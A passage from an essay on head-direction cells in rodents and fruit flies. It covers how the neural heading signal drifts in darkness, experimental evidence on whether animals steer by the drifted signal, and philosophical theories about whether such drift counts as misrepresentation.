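where δ is the offset from the baseline alignment and k is the strength of the pull. The variance then stops growing in proportion to time and levels off at D/2k. If the pull alone would shrink an offset by 63% in a minute, k is 1/60 per second. With D at 24.5 deg²/s, the variance levels off at 735 deg², a standard deviation of 27°, however long the darkness lasts. This equation is only a sketch, and breaks down for offsets near 180°, where the two ways back are equally short.

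In another set of sessions, Ajabi and colleagues showed the displaced stripe for only 20 seconds, alternating between 90° to one side and 90° to the other. The bump still reset to the stripe, but during the next dark period it returned towards baseline much faster than after a two-minute exposure. Network gain now had extra peaks at the angles that matched the displaced stripe, as if traces of several arrangements coexisted.

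To explain the drift, they propose that head-direction cells form connections with features of the enclosure that stay put when the stripe moves. In their model, these connections strengthen when a feature and a cell are active together. After 20 seconds with the displaced stripe, the old connections still dominate and pull the bump back, but after two minutes new ones have largely replaced them. The model reproduces the observed drift, but they did not record changes at synapses or identify the features involved.

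### Drift that continues after the landmark stops

Ajabi and colleagues also moved the stripe around the screen for seven minutes, at 1.5° or 3° per second. The bump followed it at both speeds, even though the mouse's self-motion signals did not include this extra rotation. After they turned the stripe off, the bump kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed, and began to settle only as it neared its baseline alignment. In at least one session it overshot that alignment before settling.

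This could happen if the rotating stripe had altered the integration gain differently for the two directions of turning. Suppose that, in an average second, a mouse turns its head 30° clockwise and 30° back. If the gain is 1.05 for clockwise turns and 0.95 for counterclockwise ones, the bump moves 31.5° clockwise and 28.5° back, so it drifts clockwise at 3° per second even though the head makes no net turn. When Ajabi and colleagues added this kind of recalibration to their model, its bump kept rotating in the dark, as it did in the mice. A constant false turning signal could produce the same average drift, but unlike unequal gains, it would keep the bump moving while the mouse held its head still.

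These results all come from three mice. The statistical tests treat sessions or stripe changes, not animals, as the samples, so one unusual mouse could strongly influence them. Even so, several different manipulations pushed the drift in the direction expected from the earlier landmarks. If this holds more widely, drift is partly systematic, and knowing what an animal recently saw would help predict which way its bump will move. Averaging the offset over many dark periods may not cancel the errors, especially if the landmark moved earlier in the session.

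### When smell replaces sight

Turning off the lights removes only visual landmarks. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, recorded head-direction cells in mice with an inherited condition that blinds them by about one month of age. The cells kept their preferred directions through ten-minute sessions and were more sharply tuned than those of sighted mice in the dark. Cells in mice blind from birth were also stable, but somewhat more broadly tuned.

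The blind mice were using smell to orient themselves. Shaving their whiskers made little difference. But when the researchers took a mouse out, rotated the uncleaned floor and put the mouse back, the preferred directions of its head-direction cells rotated with the floor. After the researchers chemically destroyed the blind mice's smell-sensing neurons, the cells appeared to lose their directional tuning. Sighted mice that had lost their sense of smell still had normally tuned cells in the light, but not in the dark.

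Yet the population's activity still formed a ring. The cells had appeared untuned because the researchers averaged over ten minutes, and each preferred direction moved a long way in that time. When they calculated a new tuning curve each time the mouse completed a full turn, about every 25 seconds, the cells were sharply tuned and their preferred directions drifted together. The bump also turned through a smaller total angle than the head, and the shortfall was greatest during fast turns. In the drift equation, g was below 1 and fell as turning speed rose. This error may not cancel when the head turns back, because the bump falls further behind the head during a fast turn one way than during a slow turn the other way.

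Asumbisa and colleagues argue that earlier reports of stable tuning in darkness probably reflect leftover visual cues or smells, which might explain why estimates of drift differ so much. Smell could also have contributed to the pull that Ajabi and colleagues observed, since odours on the platform would have stayed in place when the stripe on the screen moved. Ajabi's team spread bedding evenly over the platform before each session, but a mouse could still have left scent marks during the session.

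### Turns that barely register

The shortfall was larger in the rat pups that Bassett and colleagues recorded before the pups' eyes had opened. In the large box, where the preferred directions were unstable, the decoded turning speed rose in proportion to the actual speed but fell well short of it. In the middle of the box, the pups turned their heads at an average of 20° per second, and the decoded and actual headings diverged by about 12° per second. Near the walls, the average turning speed was 22° per second and the divergence was about 13° per second. If missed turns explained all of this divergence, the bump would have missed about 60% of each turn. Decoder noise probably accounts for some of the divergence, so the true share is likely to be lower.

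Bassett and colleagues consider this gain error the main source of the pups' drift. It might arise because signals from the inner ear are still immature, because the ring integrates those signals incompletely, or for both reasons. They could not tell which.

The pups had some way of correcting the drift. Both the drift and the shortfall in turning were smaller when a pup was near a corner, perhaps because it could feel the corner with its whiskers. The statistical evidence for less drift near corners was borderline, but a second experiment supports the finding. The cells were less stable in a circular box than in a square box with the same perimeter.

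### Losing the signal altogether

If a drifted bump's offset is known, subtracting it recovers the true heading. This correction would not work in the disoriented rats that Grieves and colleagues studied.

They recorded 71 cells in 15 rats, spinning the animals on a turntable at average speeds from about 110° to 260° per second. Some rats could move about on the turntable, while others had their heads fixed. In darkness the rats also wore blindfolds. The cells' average firing rates hardly changed, but the cells fired less in their preferred directions and more in others, particularly when the rats spun fast in the dark. Visible landmarks kept the remaining directional signal aligned with the room but did not restore its full strength.

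When the rats' heads were fixed, the cells' preferred directions slipped by 4° to 5° per second during the first six turns in darkness, while the turntable rotated at 186° per second. The bump therefore tracked about 97% or 98% of the rotation. After six to twelve turns, the directional signal had become weak. Slow drift doesn't explain this weakness, because the researchers calculated a separate tuning curve for each turn, which lasted only about two seconds.

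They recorded few cells at a time, however, so they couldn't reconstruct the whole bump. It may have broken up, or it may have moved round the ring without following the head. The cells in six simultaneously recorded pairs roughly kept their relative angles during dark rotation, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Either way, the cells' firing no longer indicated the rat's heading, so this counts as a loss of the heading signal rather than a very large offset.

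When the turntable stopped in darkness, the cells of the head-fixed rats fired three to five more bursts, at first in time with the rotation that had just ended. We would expect this if the bump kept circling for a few seconds because signals from the inner ear had not yet died away. In the drift equation, this would be a temporary false turning signal, with b large while the true turning speed was zero.

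The rats that could move around did not show these bursts. Their directional firing recovered over the next two minutes, as quickly in the dark as in the light. In the dark, however, the recovered preferred directions were at a random angle to the original ones, so the heading signal worked again but was misaligned with the room. Grieves and colleagues did not test whether these rats would then set off in the wrong direction.

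## Whether navigation follows the drifted signal

A decoded offset shows that the bump's angle differs from the head's direction, but not that anything in the animal relies on the bump. If the bump drifts 60° and nothing uses it, the mismatch is weak evidence of misrepresentation, because the activity might not represent the heading at all. But if the animal walks 60° off course after the drift, some process probably used the bump's angle as the heading. Philosophers call a process that uses a state to guide what it does a consumer of that state.

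Evidence that a consumer uses the head-direction signal varies in strength. If other spatial cells drift along with the ring, that suggests the signal reaches them, but not that it guides the animal. The evidence is much stronger if the animal's errors match the drift. It is strongest if an experimenter shifts or disrupts the signal and the animal then goes somewhere else.

### The error to expect

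Most of the tests use homing, in which an animal leaves a shelter, searches for food and then returns. In darkness it has to rely mainly on path integration, which means adding up its own movements to keep track of where it is.

Suppose a rat walks due north from its refuge to some food, so that home lies at 180°. While it is at the food, the bump slips 30° clockwise, giving an offset of +30°. If the rat turns until the bump reaches 180°, its head will actually point at 150°, and it will set off 30° to one side of the refuge. In general,

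actual heading = intended heading − offset

A head-direction cell that used to fire when the head pointed at 180° now fires at 150°, so its preferred direction has shifted by −30°. The error in the rat's path should therefore have the same sign as this shift and, in this case, the same size.

However, an animal that relies entirely on the bump can still make errors much smaller than the offset, depending on when the drift happens. If the bump was already 30° off when the rat left the refuge, the rat would register its northward walk as 30° and the way home as 210°. The bump reaches 210° when the head points at 180°, so the rat goes straight home. If the bump instead drifts steadily from 0° to 30° during the outbound walk, the rat registers the walk as about 15° on average and the way home as 195°. It then heads for 165°, an error of half the drift.

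### Grid cells that drift together

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex that each fire at many places, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. The conference abstract *A Stable Entorhinal Head Direction Signal for Steering Grid Cells* notes that models of path integration use the heading signal to steer grid cells. If the ring drifts, we would expect the grid pattern to rotate with it.

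Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, measured such a rotation in mice that ran along a virtual-reality track with their heads fixed. A straight track cuts through the triangular pattern at an angle, which the researchers worked out from the spacing of each cell's firing along the track. In complete darkness this angle drifted like a random walk, with a diffusion coefficient of 1.16 deg² per metre run. If the variance is this coefficient times the distance, the standard deviation after 100 metres is about 11°, or about 15° under the other common definition of the coefficient. The distance between firing locations changed by less than 5% over the same 100 metres, so the cells' measure of distance stayed fairly stable.

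Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells with the same spacing and orientation. When Wen and colleagues recorded several modules at once, the modules drifted together, which suggests a common source. The source can't be missed head turns, because the mice couldn't turn their heads, but it could be noise or a false turning signal. But the joint drift they reported was between grid modules, not between grid cells and head-direction cells, so the ring's role in it is still an inference.

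Jayakumar, Sueoka and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics* by recording head-direction cells and hippocampal place cells at the same time. When landmarks contradicted the animals' own movements, the path-integration gain recalibrated in step in both populations, but the dynamics of landmark control differed between them.

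An animal may still navigate correctly even if drift spreads through its whole navigation system. Wen and colleagues also found that moving the virtual landmarks distorted the grid pattern, yet the mice's behaviour could still adapt. They attribute this to learning in a region downstream of the grid cells. If a later stage can compensate for a distorted map, we can infer little from joint drift about whether the animal uses the drifted signal without measuring where it goes.

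### Errors on the way home

Stephane Valerio and Jeffrey Taube (2012) recorded head-direction cells in the anterior thalamus of blindfolded rats. Each rat left a refuge at the edge of a large circular arena, found a food pellet and carried it back. According to Taube's lecture slides, *Learning & Memory in the Head Direction Cell Circuit*, the shift in a cell's preferred direction between the refuge and the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rat's heading error on the return trip. The shift therefore accounted for about half the variation in the errors.

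In three example trials, the preferred direction shifted by −8.6°, +18.0° and −36.8°, and the rats' headings were off by −7.5°, +8.5° and −42.2°. The match was looser on other trials, including one where a shift of −22.3° went with an error of only −2.0°. We would expect some mismatch if drift accumulates during a winding search, and smells or other cues may also have helped the rats correct their headings.

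Once the rats were home, the cells usually reset to their original preferred directions if the error had been small. After large errors, they more often kept the new directions, which Taube calls remapping. One cell preferred 196° in the refuge at the start. On the first trip its preferred direction shifted by −63.8° and the rat's return was off by −43.7°. The cell then preferred 125° back in the refuge and 123° on the second trip. A decoder frozen at the start of the session would have been off by 73° on that second trip, but the rat's return was off by only 14.5°. This is the cancellation described above, in which a rotation present throughout the trip adds little error to the return. The change in preferred direction since the rats last left home, not the offset from the original calibration, predicted their errors.

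Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to mice and to grid cells in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*. They trained mice to leave a home base, search a circular arena 80 centimetres across for a lever in an unpredictable place, press it and return for food. They rotated the arena between trials so that the mice couldn't use marks on its floor to find their way home. In complete darkness the mice made larger homing errors than in the light, and the errors grew with the length of the search, but the mice still did better than chance.

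To measure drift within a single trial, Peng and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to decode the mouse's position within the repeating grid pattern. They calculated a direction of movement from changes in the decoded position, and took the angle between this and the actual direction as the error. They averaged the error over each dark trial and correlated it with the direction in which the mouse ran home. The correlations were mostly positive across the 24 sessions they analysed, whether they measured drift during the search, at the lever or on the run home. Drift during the search is the best evidence of the three because it occurred before the mouse set off for home.

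When a mouse reached the lever, the grid pattern also shifted to a fixed position relative to the lever. It did not systematically rotate, so the directional error that had built up during the search remained. An object can therefore reset the position signal without correcting the error in the direction signal.

One of the seven mice in this analysis supplied half the sessions, but the main conclusions held when Peng and colleagues left it out. The larger limitation is that they decoded drift from grid cells. In other research, inactivating head-direction cells disrupted grid firing, so the ring is a likely source of the drift, but Peng and colleagues did not compare the ring and grid cells directly. *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* (Najafian Jazi, Tymorek and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar link in the hippocampus earlier, using the same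 task. About a quarter of firing fields kept a fixed position relative to the lever, and 24% of the cells with such a field predicted the mouse's homing direction.

None of these correlations proves that the animal steers by the ring. Faulty signals from the inner ear could feed both the ring and a separate system that guides the animal home, and their errors would then match even if the animal never used the ring.

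### Moving or disrupting the signal

Ruling out a common cause requires interfering with the signal. Butler and colleagues (2017) used light to silence the nucleus prepositus in rats, a brainstem region that provides input to the head-direction circuit. In darkness, head-direction cells then lost their stable directions, although the rats moved about normally. The same treatment during a homing task made the rats set off in the wrong direction, with errors in the range one would expect from the cells' instability.

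Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019) point out in *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior* that the researchers recorded the cells and the homing errors separately, so they couldn't check whether a particular shift of the bump led to a corresponding homing error. Silencing a region upstream of the ring might also disturb other signals the rat needs for homing. The experiment makes it likely that homing in the dark depends on the head-direction system, but the evidence that the rats followed a specific wrong angle comes mainly from Valerio and Taube's correlation.

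In fruit flies, researchers can move the bump directly. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes experiments by Jonathan Green and others in Gaby Maimon's laboratory (2019). The team tethered flies on an air-cushioned ball inside a cylinder of LEDs with one bright vertical bar. The flies often kept the bar at the same angle for tens of minutes. If the bar jumped to one side, they slowed down and turned until it was back in place.

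The researchers then rotated the bump by stimulating the flies' compass neurons, without changing their surroundings. The flies again slowed down and turned by an angle corresponding to the rotation. If a fly had been on course, this turn would have taken it off course. A separate system that only shared the ring's inputs could not explain these turns, because the researchers changed the compass neurons and not the inputs.

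Later work identified circuits that could do the steering. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that compares the fly's heading with its goal, both measured relative to the surroundings, and converts the difference into a signal to turn left or right. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) examines three populations of cells that link the compass to the locomotor system. Each population compares a common goal direction with its own copy of the heading signal, and the three copies are rotated about 120° from one another. One population becomes active when the fly points left of its goal and drives a right turn, and its mirror image does the reverse. The third increases the speed of steering when the fly is far off its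 goal.

This gives the fly's ring a consumer in the full sense. If the goal is north and the bump has drifted 60° clockwise of the true heading, the left and right steering commands balance when the bump reaches north. The fly then walks 60° counterclockwise of its goal. The wiring has no separate check on the true heading at that stage.

### Where behaviour does not follow the cells

Damage to the head-direction system often doesn't leave rats and mice badly lost, which suggests that they rely on it less heavily than these flies do. In the lesion studies that Dudchenko and colleagues review, damage to the lateral mammillary nuclei, an early stage of the circuit, had no effect on a standard task in which animals alternate between the arms of a T-shaped maze. It caused only mild, temporary trouble in a water maze, where rats have to find a hidden platform. Rats with damage to the parts of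 the anterior thalamus that contain head-direction cells did worse at first on both kinds of task but improved with training. By contrast, damage to the hippocampus severely and consistently impairs performance on many spatial tasks.

Damage to the head-direction circuit impairs homing more clearly, but not always. Rats with damage to the dorsal tegmental nucleus, which lies near the start of the circuit, made larger errors on the way home, though they still did better than chance. Only about one in eight neurons there are head-direction cells, and most of the others respond to how fast the head turns, so the damage may have affected homing in some way other than by disrupting the head-direction signal. Rats without a postsubiculum returned home as well as healthy rats, even when they could see no landmarks outside the apparatus.

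Evidence from recordings of head-direction cells is also mixed. In a 2004 experiment by Muir and Taube, rats learned one indirect route to a reward and then faced a maze with several routes, one of which led straight to it. The rats' choices varied from trial to trial, while the cells kept their preferred directions. Taube concludes that the directional information was present when the rats chose wrongly, but they did not use it.

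Golob and colleagues (2001) found the opposite mismatch. They trained rats to find water in one corner of a square box with a card on the wall, then moved them to a rectangular box with the same card. The rats chose the correct corner 78% of the time, even though the cells' preferred directions shifted by more than 72° in 12 of 13 sessions. If the rats had steered by the bump, most should have gone to the wrong corner.

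The most likely reason is that the rats could see the card and didn't need the head-direction signal. An experiment by Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) supports this. Rats clinging to the underside of a board had to reach an escape hole while their head-direction cells lost their directional firing. They still reached the hole from either of two familiar starting points, probably by habit, but failed from a new one. Rats can therefore run a learned route without the signal, but seem to need it to work out a new one.

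Given these findings, the claim that animals use the head-direction signal to navigate can apply only to particular tasks. It could still hold in darkness, because the clearest mismatches come from tasks with visible landmarks, whereas the drift occurs when landmarks are missing. In Dudchenko and colleagues' review, the cells also predicted homing better than they predicted choices between arms or corners. In one of the homing studies the review cites, van der Meer and colleagues (2010) slowly turned a platform by 90° while rats waited in the middle. The rats' choice of nest shifted correspondingly, and changes in the cells' preferred directions correlated with those choices.

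Rats without a postsubiculum still homed well, and this result is harder to set aside because their homing did not depend on visual landmarks. Dudchenko and colleagues suggest that the brain has spare copies of the signal, so removing one region may leave working head-direction cells in others, such as the lateral mammillary nuclei, that could guide the rat. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim that rats navigate by the signal harder to test, because a surviving copy could explain why almost any impairment was mild. A fair test would need to disrupt the signal throughout the circuit, or at a stage that all the copies depend on, as Butler and colleagues tried to do.

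The brain may also contain more than one kind of head-direction cell. Jacob and colleagues (2017) recorded from the retrosplenial cortex of rats moving between two connected chambers, which had identical cards on opposite walls. Some cells kept one preferred direction throughout, as traditional head-direction cells do, but others reversed theirs when the rat passed through the doorway. Dudchenko and colleagues propose that the reversing cells mainly follow visible features and could guide choices based on them, while the traditional cells guide homing. When a rat goes to the correct corner despite a rotated bump, the experimenters may have recorded head-direction cells that the rat was not using for that choice.

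## Judging whether a drifted signal misrepresents heading

Suppose a rat leaves its refuge just as the lights go out, with its head and the bump both at 0°. Some minutes later its head is at 90° and the bump is at 130°, an offset of +40°. The rat then turns its head 60° clockwise, to 150°, but the bump moves only 57°, to 187°. The offset is now +37°.

How wrong the bump is depends on what it represents. The table compares four possibilities, treating the moment the lights went out as the last landmark fix (the last time a visible landmark set the bump).

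| Candidate content | What would make it true | What is the case | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present heading | The head points at 187° | It points at 150° | 37° |
| Net turn since the last landmark fix | The head has turned 187° | It has turned 150° | 37° |
| Latest turn alone | The head has just turned 57° | It has just turned 60° | 3° |
| Heading in the light, or whatever integration gives in the dark | Integration gives 187° | It gives 187° | None |

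The bump is equally wrong about present heading and net turn because it was correct at the fix. If the landmark had been out of place, so that the bump read 0° while the head pointed at 20°, the same turns would have brought the head to 170°. The bump at 187° would be 37° wrong about the net turn but only 17° wrong about the heading in the room. Valerio and Taube's results with homing rats fit somewhat better with the signal representing net turn, since a rotation already present when a rat set out did little harm to its homing.

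The latest turn is a possible content of the bump's movement, whereas the other candidates are possible contents of its position. The movement can be accurate while the position is wrong, just as a walker can measure her last hundred metres almost perfectly and still be a kilometre from where she thinks she is. In Valerio and Taube's rats, the homing errors correlated with the shift that had built up over the whole search, which suggests that the rats steered by the bump's position.

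The disjunctive content in the last row can never be false. The recordings alone give us no reason to reject it, so any reason would have to come from a theory of content.

### Causes and information

Under Dretske's original notion of information, the bump carries the information that the head points at 187° only if, in the circumstances, the head could not be pointing anywhere else. That condition fails after some minutes in the dark, so the bump no longer carries the information. But a state isn't false just because it carries no information.

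If we ask only for a probable connection, the disjunction problem returns. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the inequality behind it:

P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R)

Here R is the internal state, and C₁ and C₂ are conditions in the world. Suppose that when the bump is at 187°, the head is within 10° of 187° on 70% of occasions and within 10° of 150° on another 5%. Then "near 187° or near 150°" is true 75% of the time. If the content were whichever condition correlated best with the state, this disjunction would be a better candidate than "near 187°" alone, and a condition that is never false would be better than either.

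Fodor tried to prevent this in 1990 by considering which causal links depend on which others. Foxes cause *dog* thoughts only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause them even if foxes never did. Similarly, a head at 150° can put the bump at 187° only because the ring's states are causally linked to headings, and if the turning signals were perfect, the drift would disappear but that link would remain. By this reasoning, the bump means that the head points at 187°, which is wrong by 37°.

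Unfortunately, the same reasoning also applies to the turning signals, which come between the head's movement and the bump. In the dark, turns of the head move the bump only through these signals, while false turning signals can move it without any turn of the head. By that asymmetry, the bump would mean that the turning signals add up to 187°, which may well be true. A defender of Fodor could reply that landmarks also set the bump, by a separate route, and that heading is what the two routes have in common. This reply seems fair, but it depends on whether something other than turning signals can correct the ring.

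Dretske's later theory gives the bump the function of indicating heading, so a drifted bump is false. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that such theories, which base content on an animal's past, face a persistent tension between fixing a definite content and allowing for error. For the rat, if only well-lit occasions gave the bump its function, its content is heading and drift is an error, but we have picked those occasions to get that answer. If dark occasions count too, the bump has often been at 187° while the head faced another direction, and its content is disjunctive again.

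### What the ring is for

Teleosemantic theories try to resolve the tension by appealing to what past states did for the animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they all derive the difference between correct and incorrect representation from biological functions, which they treat as a matter of fact. They differ on whose function counts. Papineau (2016) explains the choice in *Teleosemantics* with the example of a monkey's alarm call. In Ruth Millikan's terms, which he borrows, the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer.

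On Karen Neander's theory, a state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The head-direction circuit would have the function of putting the bump at 187° in response to a heading of 187°. It does this using turning signals, but on this theory they are only the means. The bump represents heading, the more distant thing that the circuit was selected to respond to, so the drifted bump is wrong by 37°.

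On Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. Steering by the bump helped past animals when the bump matched their heading, so the bump represents that match as holding. Suppose the rat's refuge now lies one metre away at 270°, and the rat stored that direction before the drift. The rat turns until the bump reads 270°, but its head then points at 233°, and its path misses the refuge by 60 centimetres. The steering fails because the bump doesn't match the heading, so the bump is again false by 37°.

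The verdict changes if the rat stored the direction after the drift, because it would then have stored 307°, turned until its head pointed at 270° and walked straight home. So on a consumer-based theory, the only offsets that are errors are those that misalign the bump with the directions the animal steers by.

Shea, whose theory also draws on functions, rules out rival contents by choosing the correspondence whose improvement would most directly improve the animal's chances of success. Bringing the bump closer to the heading would get the rat home more often. Bringing it closer to the sum of the turning signals wouldn't help when those signals were wrong, and in our case the bump may already match their sum. The correspondence with "whatever integration gives" can't be improved at all, and because it holds on both successful and failed trips, it explains neither. This seems the best reason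 to reject the disjunctive content, and one could accept it without accepting the rest of Shea's theory.

Natural selection probably shaped the ring partly for use in the dark. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) lists memory for orientation without visual input among the things a compass network needs. Elber-Dorozko, in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, also includes holding a direction without input among the features that make a ring attractor suitable for this role. Rats and mice are active mainly at night, so their ancestors must often have navigated without landmarks. If so, a ring that drifts is working properly, doing what selection favoured as well as its noisy signals allow.

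Accounts differ on whether the bump can misrepresent heading when nothing is broken. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, defines misrepresentation as a malfunction of tracking (the causal or informational relation between a state and what it is about) and judges malfunction by comparison with other instances of the same type. If the instances are whole rings, a ring that drifts no more than other rats' rings isn't malfunctioning, so its bump doesn't misrepresent. If the instances are momentary states of one ring, the drifted state fails to do what the same state does in the light, so it does misrepresent.

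Shea distinguishes falsehood from malfunction. Prey animals often bolt from harmless noises, because a needless dash does much less harm than a missed predator. When they do, they represent danger where there is none, although their mechanisms are working as evolution shaped them. Drift is well described as an inaccuracy of this kind, without a malfunction. The ring's history of drifting doesn't make drift part of its content, because the ring helped animals to the extent that it stayed near the true heading.

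Elber-Dorozko argues that the evidence for such a function is strong in the fly, whose direction-tuned neurons lie in an anatomical ring in order of preferred direction. It is hard to see how that arrangement would arise unless selection had shaped it for representing heading. In the mouse, the head-direction cells are scattered among other cells. They might belong to a larger population with some other role in navigation, and some might correlate with heading only as a by-product. But Elber-Dorozko also argues that little can be concluded from failing to find the expected anatomy, so the scattering makes the mouse's case weaker than the fly's but isn't evidence against it. Behavioural evidence from homing gives the mouse's case some further support.

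Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object to any theory that bases content on history, because an animal's evolutionary past lies outside the animal and can play no causal role inside it now. Shea accepts the historical view's odd consequence that if a duplicate of our rat came together by chance a minute ago, its bump at 187° would not yet be false. The duplicate's states would start to acquire content only after it had interacted with its surroundings for a while. His reason is that a history is what makes reaching home a success and missing it a failure, and without that difference there would be nothing for false content to explain.

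### What the ring's structure adds

Structural theories start from the resemblance between a map and its territory. In Shea's definition, a structural correspondence holds between internal states vᵢ and things in the world when some mapping f preserves a relation:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

For the ring, V can be "is 60° clockwise of" among bump positions and H the same relation among headings. Such correspondences are easy to find. For example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one can define a relation among the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator lives. But the monkeys don't use that relation, so it doesn't contribute to what the calls mean. Shea therefore requires that later processing be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and that the matching relation in the world matter to what the animal does. The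 fly's steering circuits, which compare the bump with a goal direction, seem to meet both conditions.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, defend a similar view against the charge that structural representations are only detectors. Their example of a detector is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. The strip's shapes happen to be ordered like the temperatures, but the thermostat would still work if the strip's shape at 33°C were closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, provided that each shape switched the heating correctly. The ring, by contrast, can add up turns only because its states are in the right order. If the state for 90° lay between the states for 200° and 210°, a turning signal that should move the bump from 80° to 90° would move it somewhere else.

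They also hold that the resemblance itself causes success. Rotating the bump changes where an animal goes, but the animal's success depends on how the bump relates to the world. If an experimenter rotated a rat's bump by 37° and moved its refuge to match, the rat would still get home. Facts about the neurons alone therefore can't explain why one trip succeeds and another fails.

Structure alone, however, does not determine whether the 37° error is a misrepresentation. Under the mapping that holds in the light, f(θ) = θ, the bump at 187° corresponds to a heading of 187°. Under another mapping, g(θ) = θ − 37°, the same bump corresponds to 150°, the true heading. Rotating every angle by 37° leaves the differences between them unchanged, so g preserves the ring's relations as well as f does. Structure alone can reveal only the fault in the latest turn, where 57° on the ring corresponds to 60°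 in the world.

To choose between f and g, we need something that ties positions on the ring to directions in the room. In Shea's treatment of place cells, the connections among the cells supply the structure, and each cell's correlation with a location as the rat moves about helps tie that structure to particular places. By analogy, f would be the right choice because it fits how the bump matches heading while landmarks are in view. The drifted bump then misrepresents heading by 37°, but that conclusion depends on correlation and function as much as on resemblance.

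### Content as a gloss

On Frances Egan's view, the theories above all attribute too much to the neurons. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, describe her view as a deflationary account, on which the explanatory contents are mathematical. On this account, the ring computes an integral. Neuroscientists add the informal gloss that the result stands for a heading, to show how the calculation helps an animal navigate.

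The rat's 37° error can then be divided into errors in the ring's input and errors in its calculation. If the signals for the latest turn came to 57° and the bump moved 57°, the ring added them correctly and the error came from its input. If the signals came to 60° and the bump still moved 57°, the ring's calculation was off by 3°. The bump is wrong by 37° only under the gloss "present heading", and a neuroscientist with different interests might choose a different gloss.

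Hacohen reaches a related position through a different argument, on which a part has a function relative to an explanation of what a larger system can do. Nerve fibres from the inner ear represent the head's velocity relative to an explanation of how the eyes stay fixed on a target while the head moves, because that explanation relies on how their firing tracks velocity. Likewise, the bump would represent heading relative to an explanation of homing. Someone explaining only how the ring adds up turns might not need to mention heading.

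Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests that representational language lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, describe one of its parts in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion, which helps them work out the gears whether or not the gears really represent the Moon. Similarly, describing the bump as a heading lets a neuroscientist use the geometry of turning to predict the activity of cells. If the description does only this, drift makes the neuroscientist's model of the neurons inaccurate, but the neurons themselves don't misrepresent heading.

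Bechtel rejects this picture in *Investigating neural representations*. He argues that neuroscientists are committed to their claims about representations, which guide what they investigate next as they work out a mechanism. That describes the research fairly, but a gloss could guide research too. The offset also helps to predict where a rat will walk, whatever anyone calls it, and this is harder to reconcile with Egan's view. Egan could still accept the prediction and deny only that the word "false" adds to it. The two sides can therefore agree on every measurement and disagree about whether falsehood is part of the explanation or part of how we describe it.

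### Wrong, or only relabelled?

The main objection to calling drift misrepresentation comes from the mapping g, because the zero on the ring is arbitrary. If the bump has slipped 37° and the place and grid cells have rotated with it, every relation among directions and places is intact. A bump at 187° now has the role that a bump at 150° used to have. Perhaps the map has only been relabelled, and is no more wrong than a paper map turned round on a table.

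A rotated map is wrong if the animal still steers by something it stored before the rotation. The rat in our example stored its refuge at 270° before the drift and missed it by 60 centimetres. A watch that runs 37 minutes ahead is wrong in the same way if its owner uses it to catch a train scheduled by the old time, even though it would be right for a time zone that nobody uses. Valerio and Taube's rats made errors of this kind, and the relabelling objection can't explain them if everything relevant rotated together.

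The objector could still reply that the rat's error shows that the bump and the stored direction disagree, but not which one is wrong. Perhaps the bump is correct under its new labels and the stored direction is out of date, since the refuge now lies at 307° on the rotated ring.

A reset realigns the bump with a familiar landmark, so the old stored direction fits again. Since the reset changes the bump rather than the stored direction, it suggests that the old labels still applied. One could test this by checking whether rats home correctly immediately after a reset, before they can relearn where the refuge is.

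But a reset shows only which standard the ring returns to, not that the animal has noticed an error or that the standard is correct. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that a state misrepresents only if the system can, at least in principle, discover the mistake, as a person who has taken a rope for a snake can later find out. The network they simulate has separate error units, some of which respond when an expected feature is missing and others when an unexpected one is present. A ring attractor can reset without any such units, because the landmark's input pulls the bump along. If an experimenter has moved the landmark, a reset may even take the bump further from the true heading.

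The relabelling objection is right when everything that uses the state has adjusted to the change, because no error is then left. After remapping, Valerio and Taube's rats could home well in the new alignment, just as the person in Baker and colleagues' prism example can learn to reach accurately. Similarly, a 37° offset would never have been an error if it had been present throughout an animal's life and the animal's steering had adjusted to match.

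The reply to the objection therefore applies only to directions that an animal stored before the drift and relies on afterwards. The evidence that steering follows the bump is also more direct for flies than for rats. A rat that only sits in the dark provides no evidence either way. If the teleosemantic theories are right, its bump may still be false, as an alarm call can be false when no other monkey hears it.

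### Sceptics about neural maps

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, denies that anyone has found a structural representation in the brain. Following Gładziejewski, the paper sets four conditions for such a representation. The vehicle must resemble its target in structure, and that resemblance must guide the system's actions towards the target. The resemblance must also be able to guide action when the vehicle is decoupled from the target, and the system must be able to detect the errors the vehicle produces. Facchin examines single neurons, neuronal maps and activation spaces, and argues that none qualifies. The ring is a shape in an activation space, so the conclusion would cover it.

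The ring meets the resemblance condition fairly well. Facchin requires a one-to-one mapping, which a map violates if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome. The same position of the activity bump can correspond to different headings in different rooms, but within one room each position corresponds to a different heading. The ring also guides action, at least in flies and probably in homing rats.

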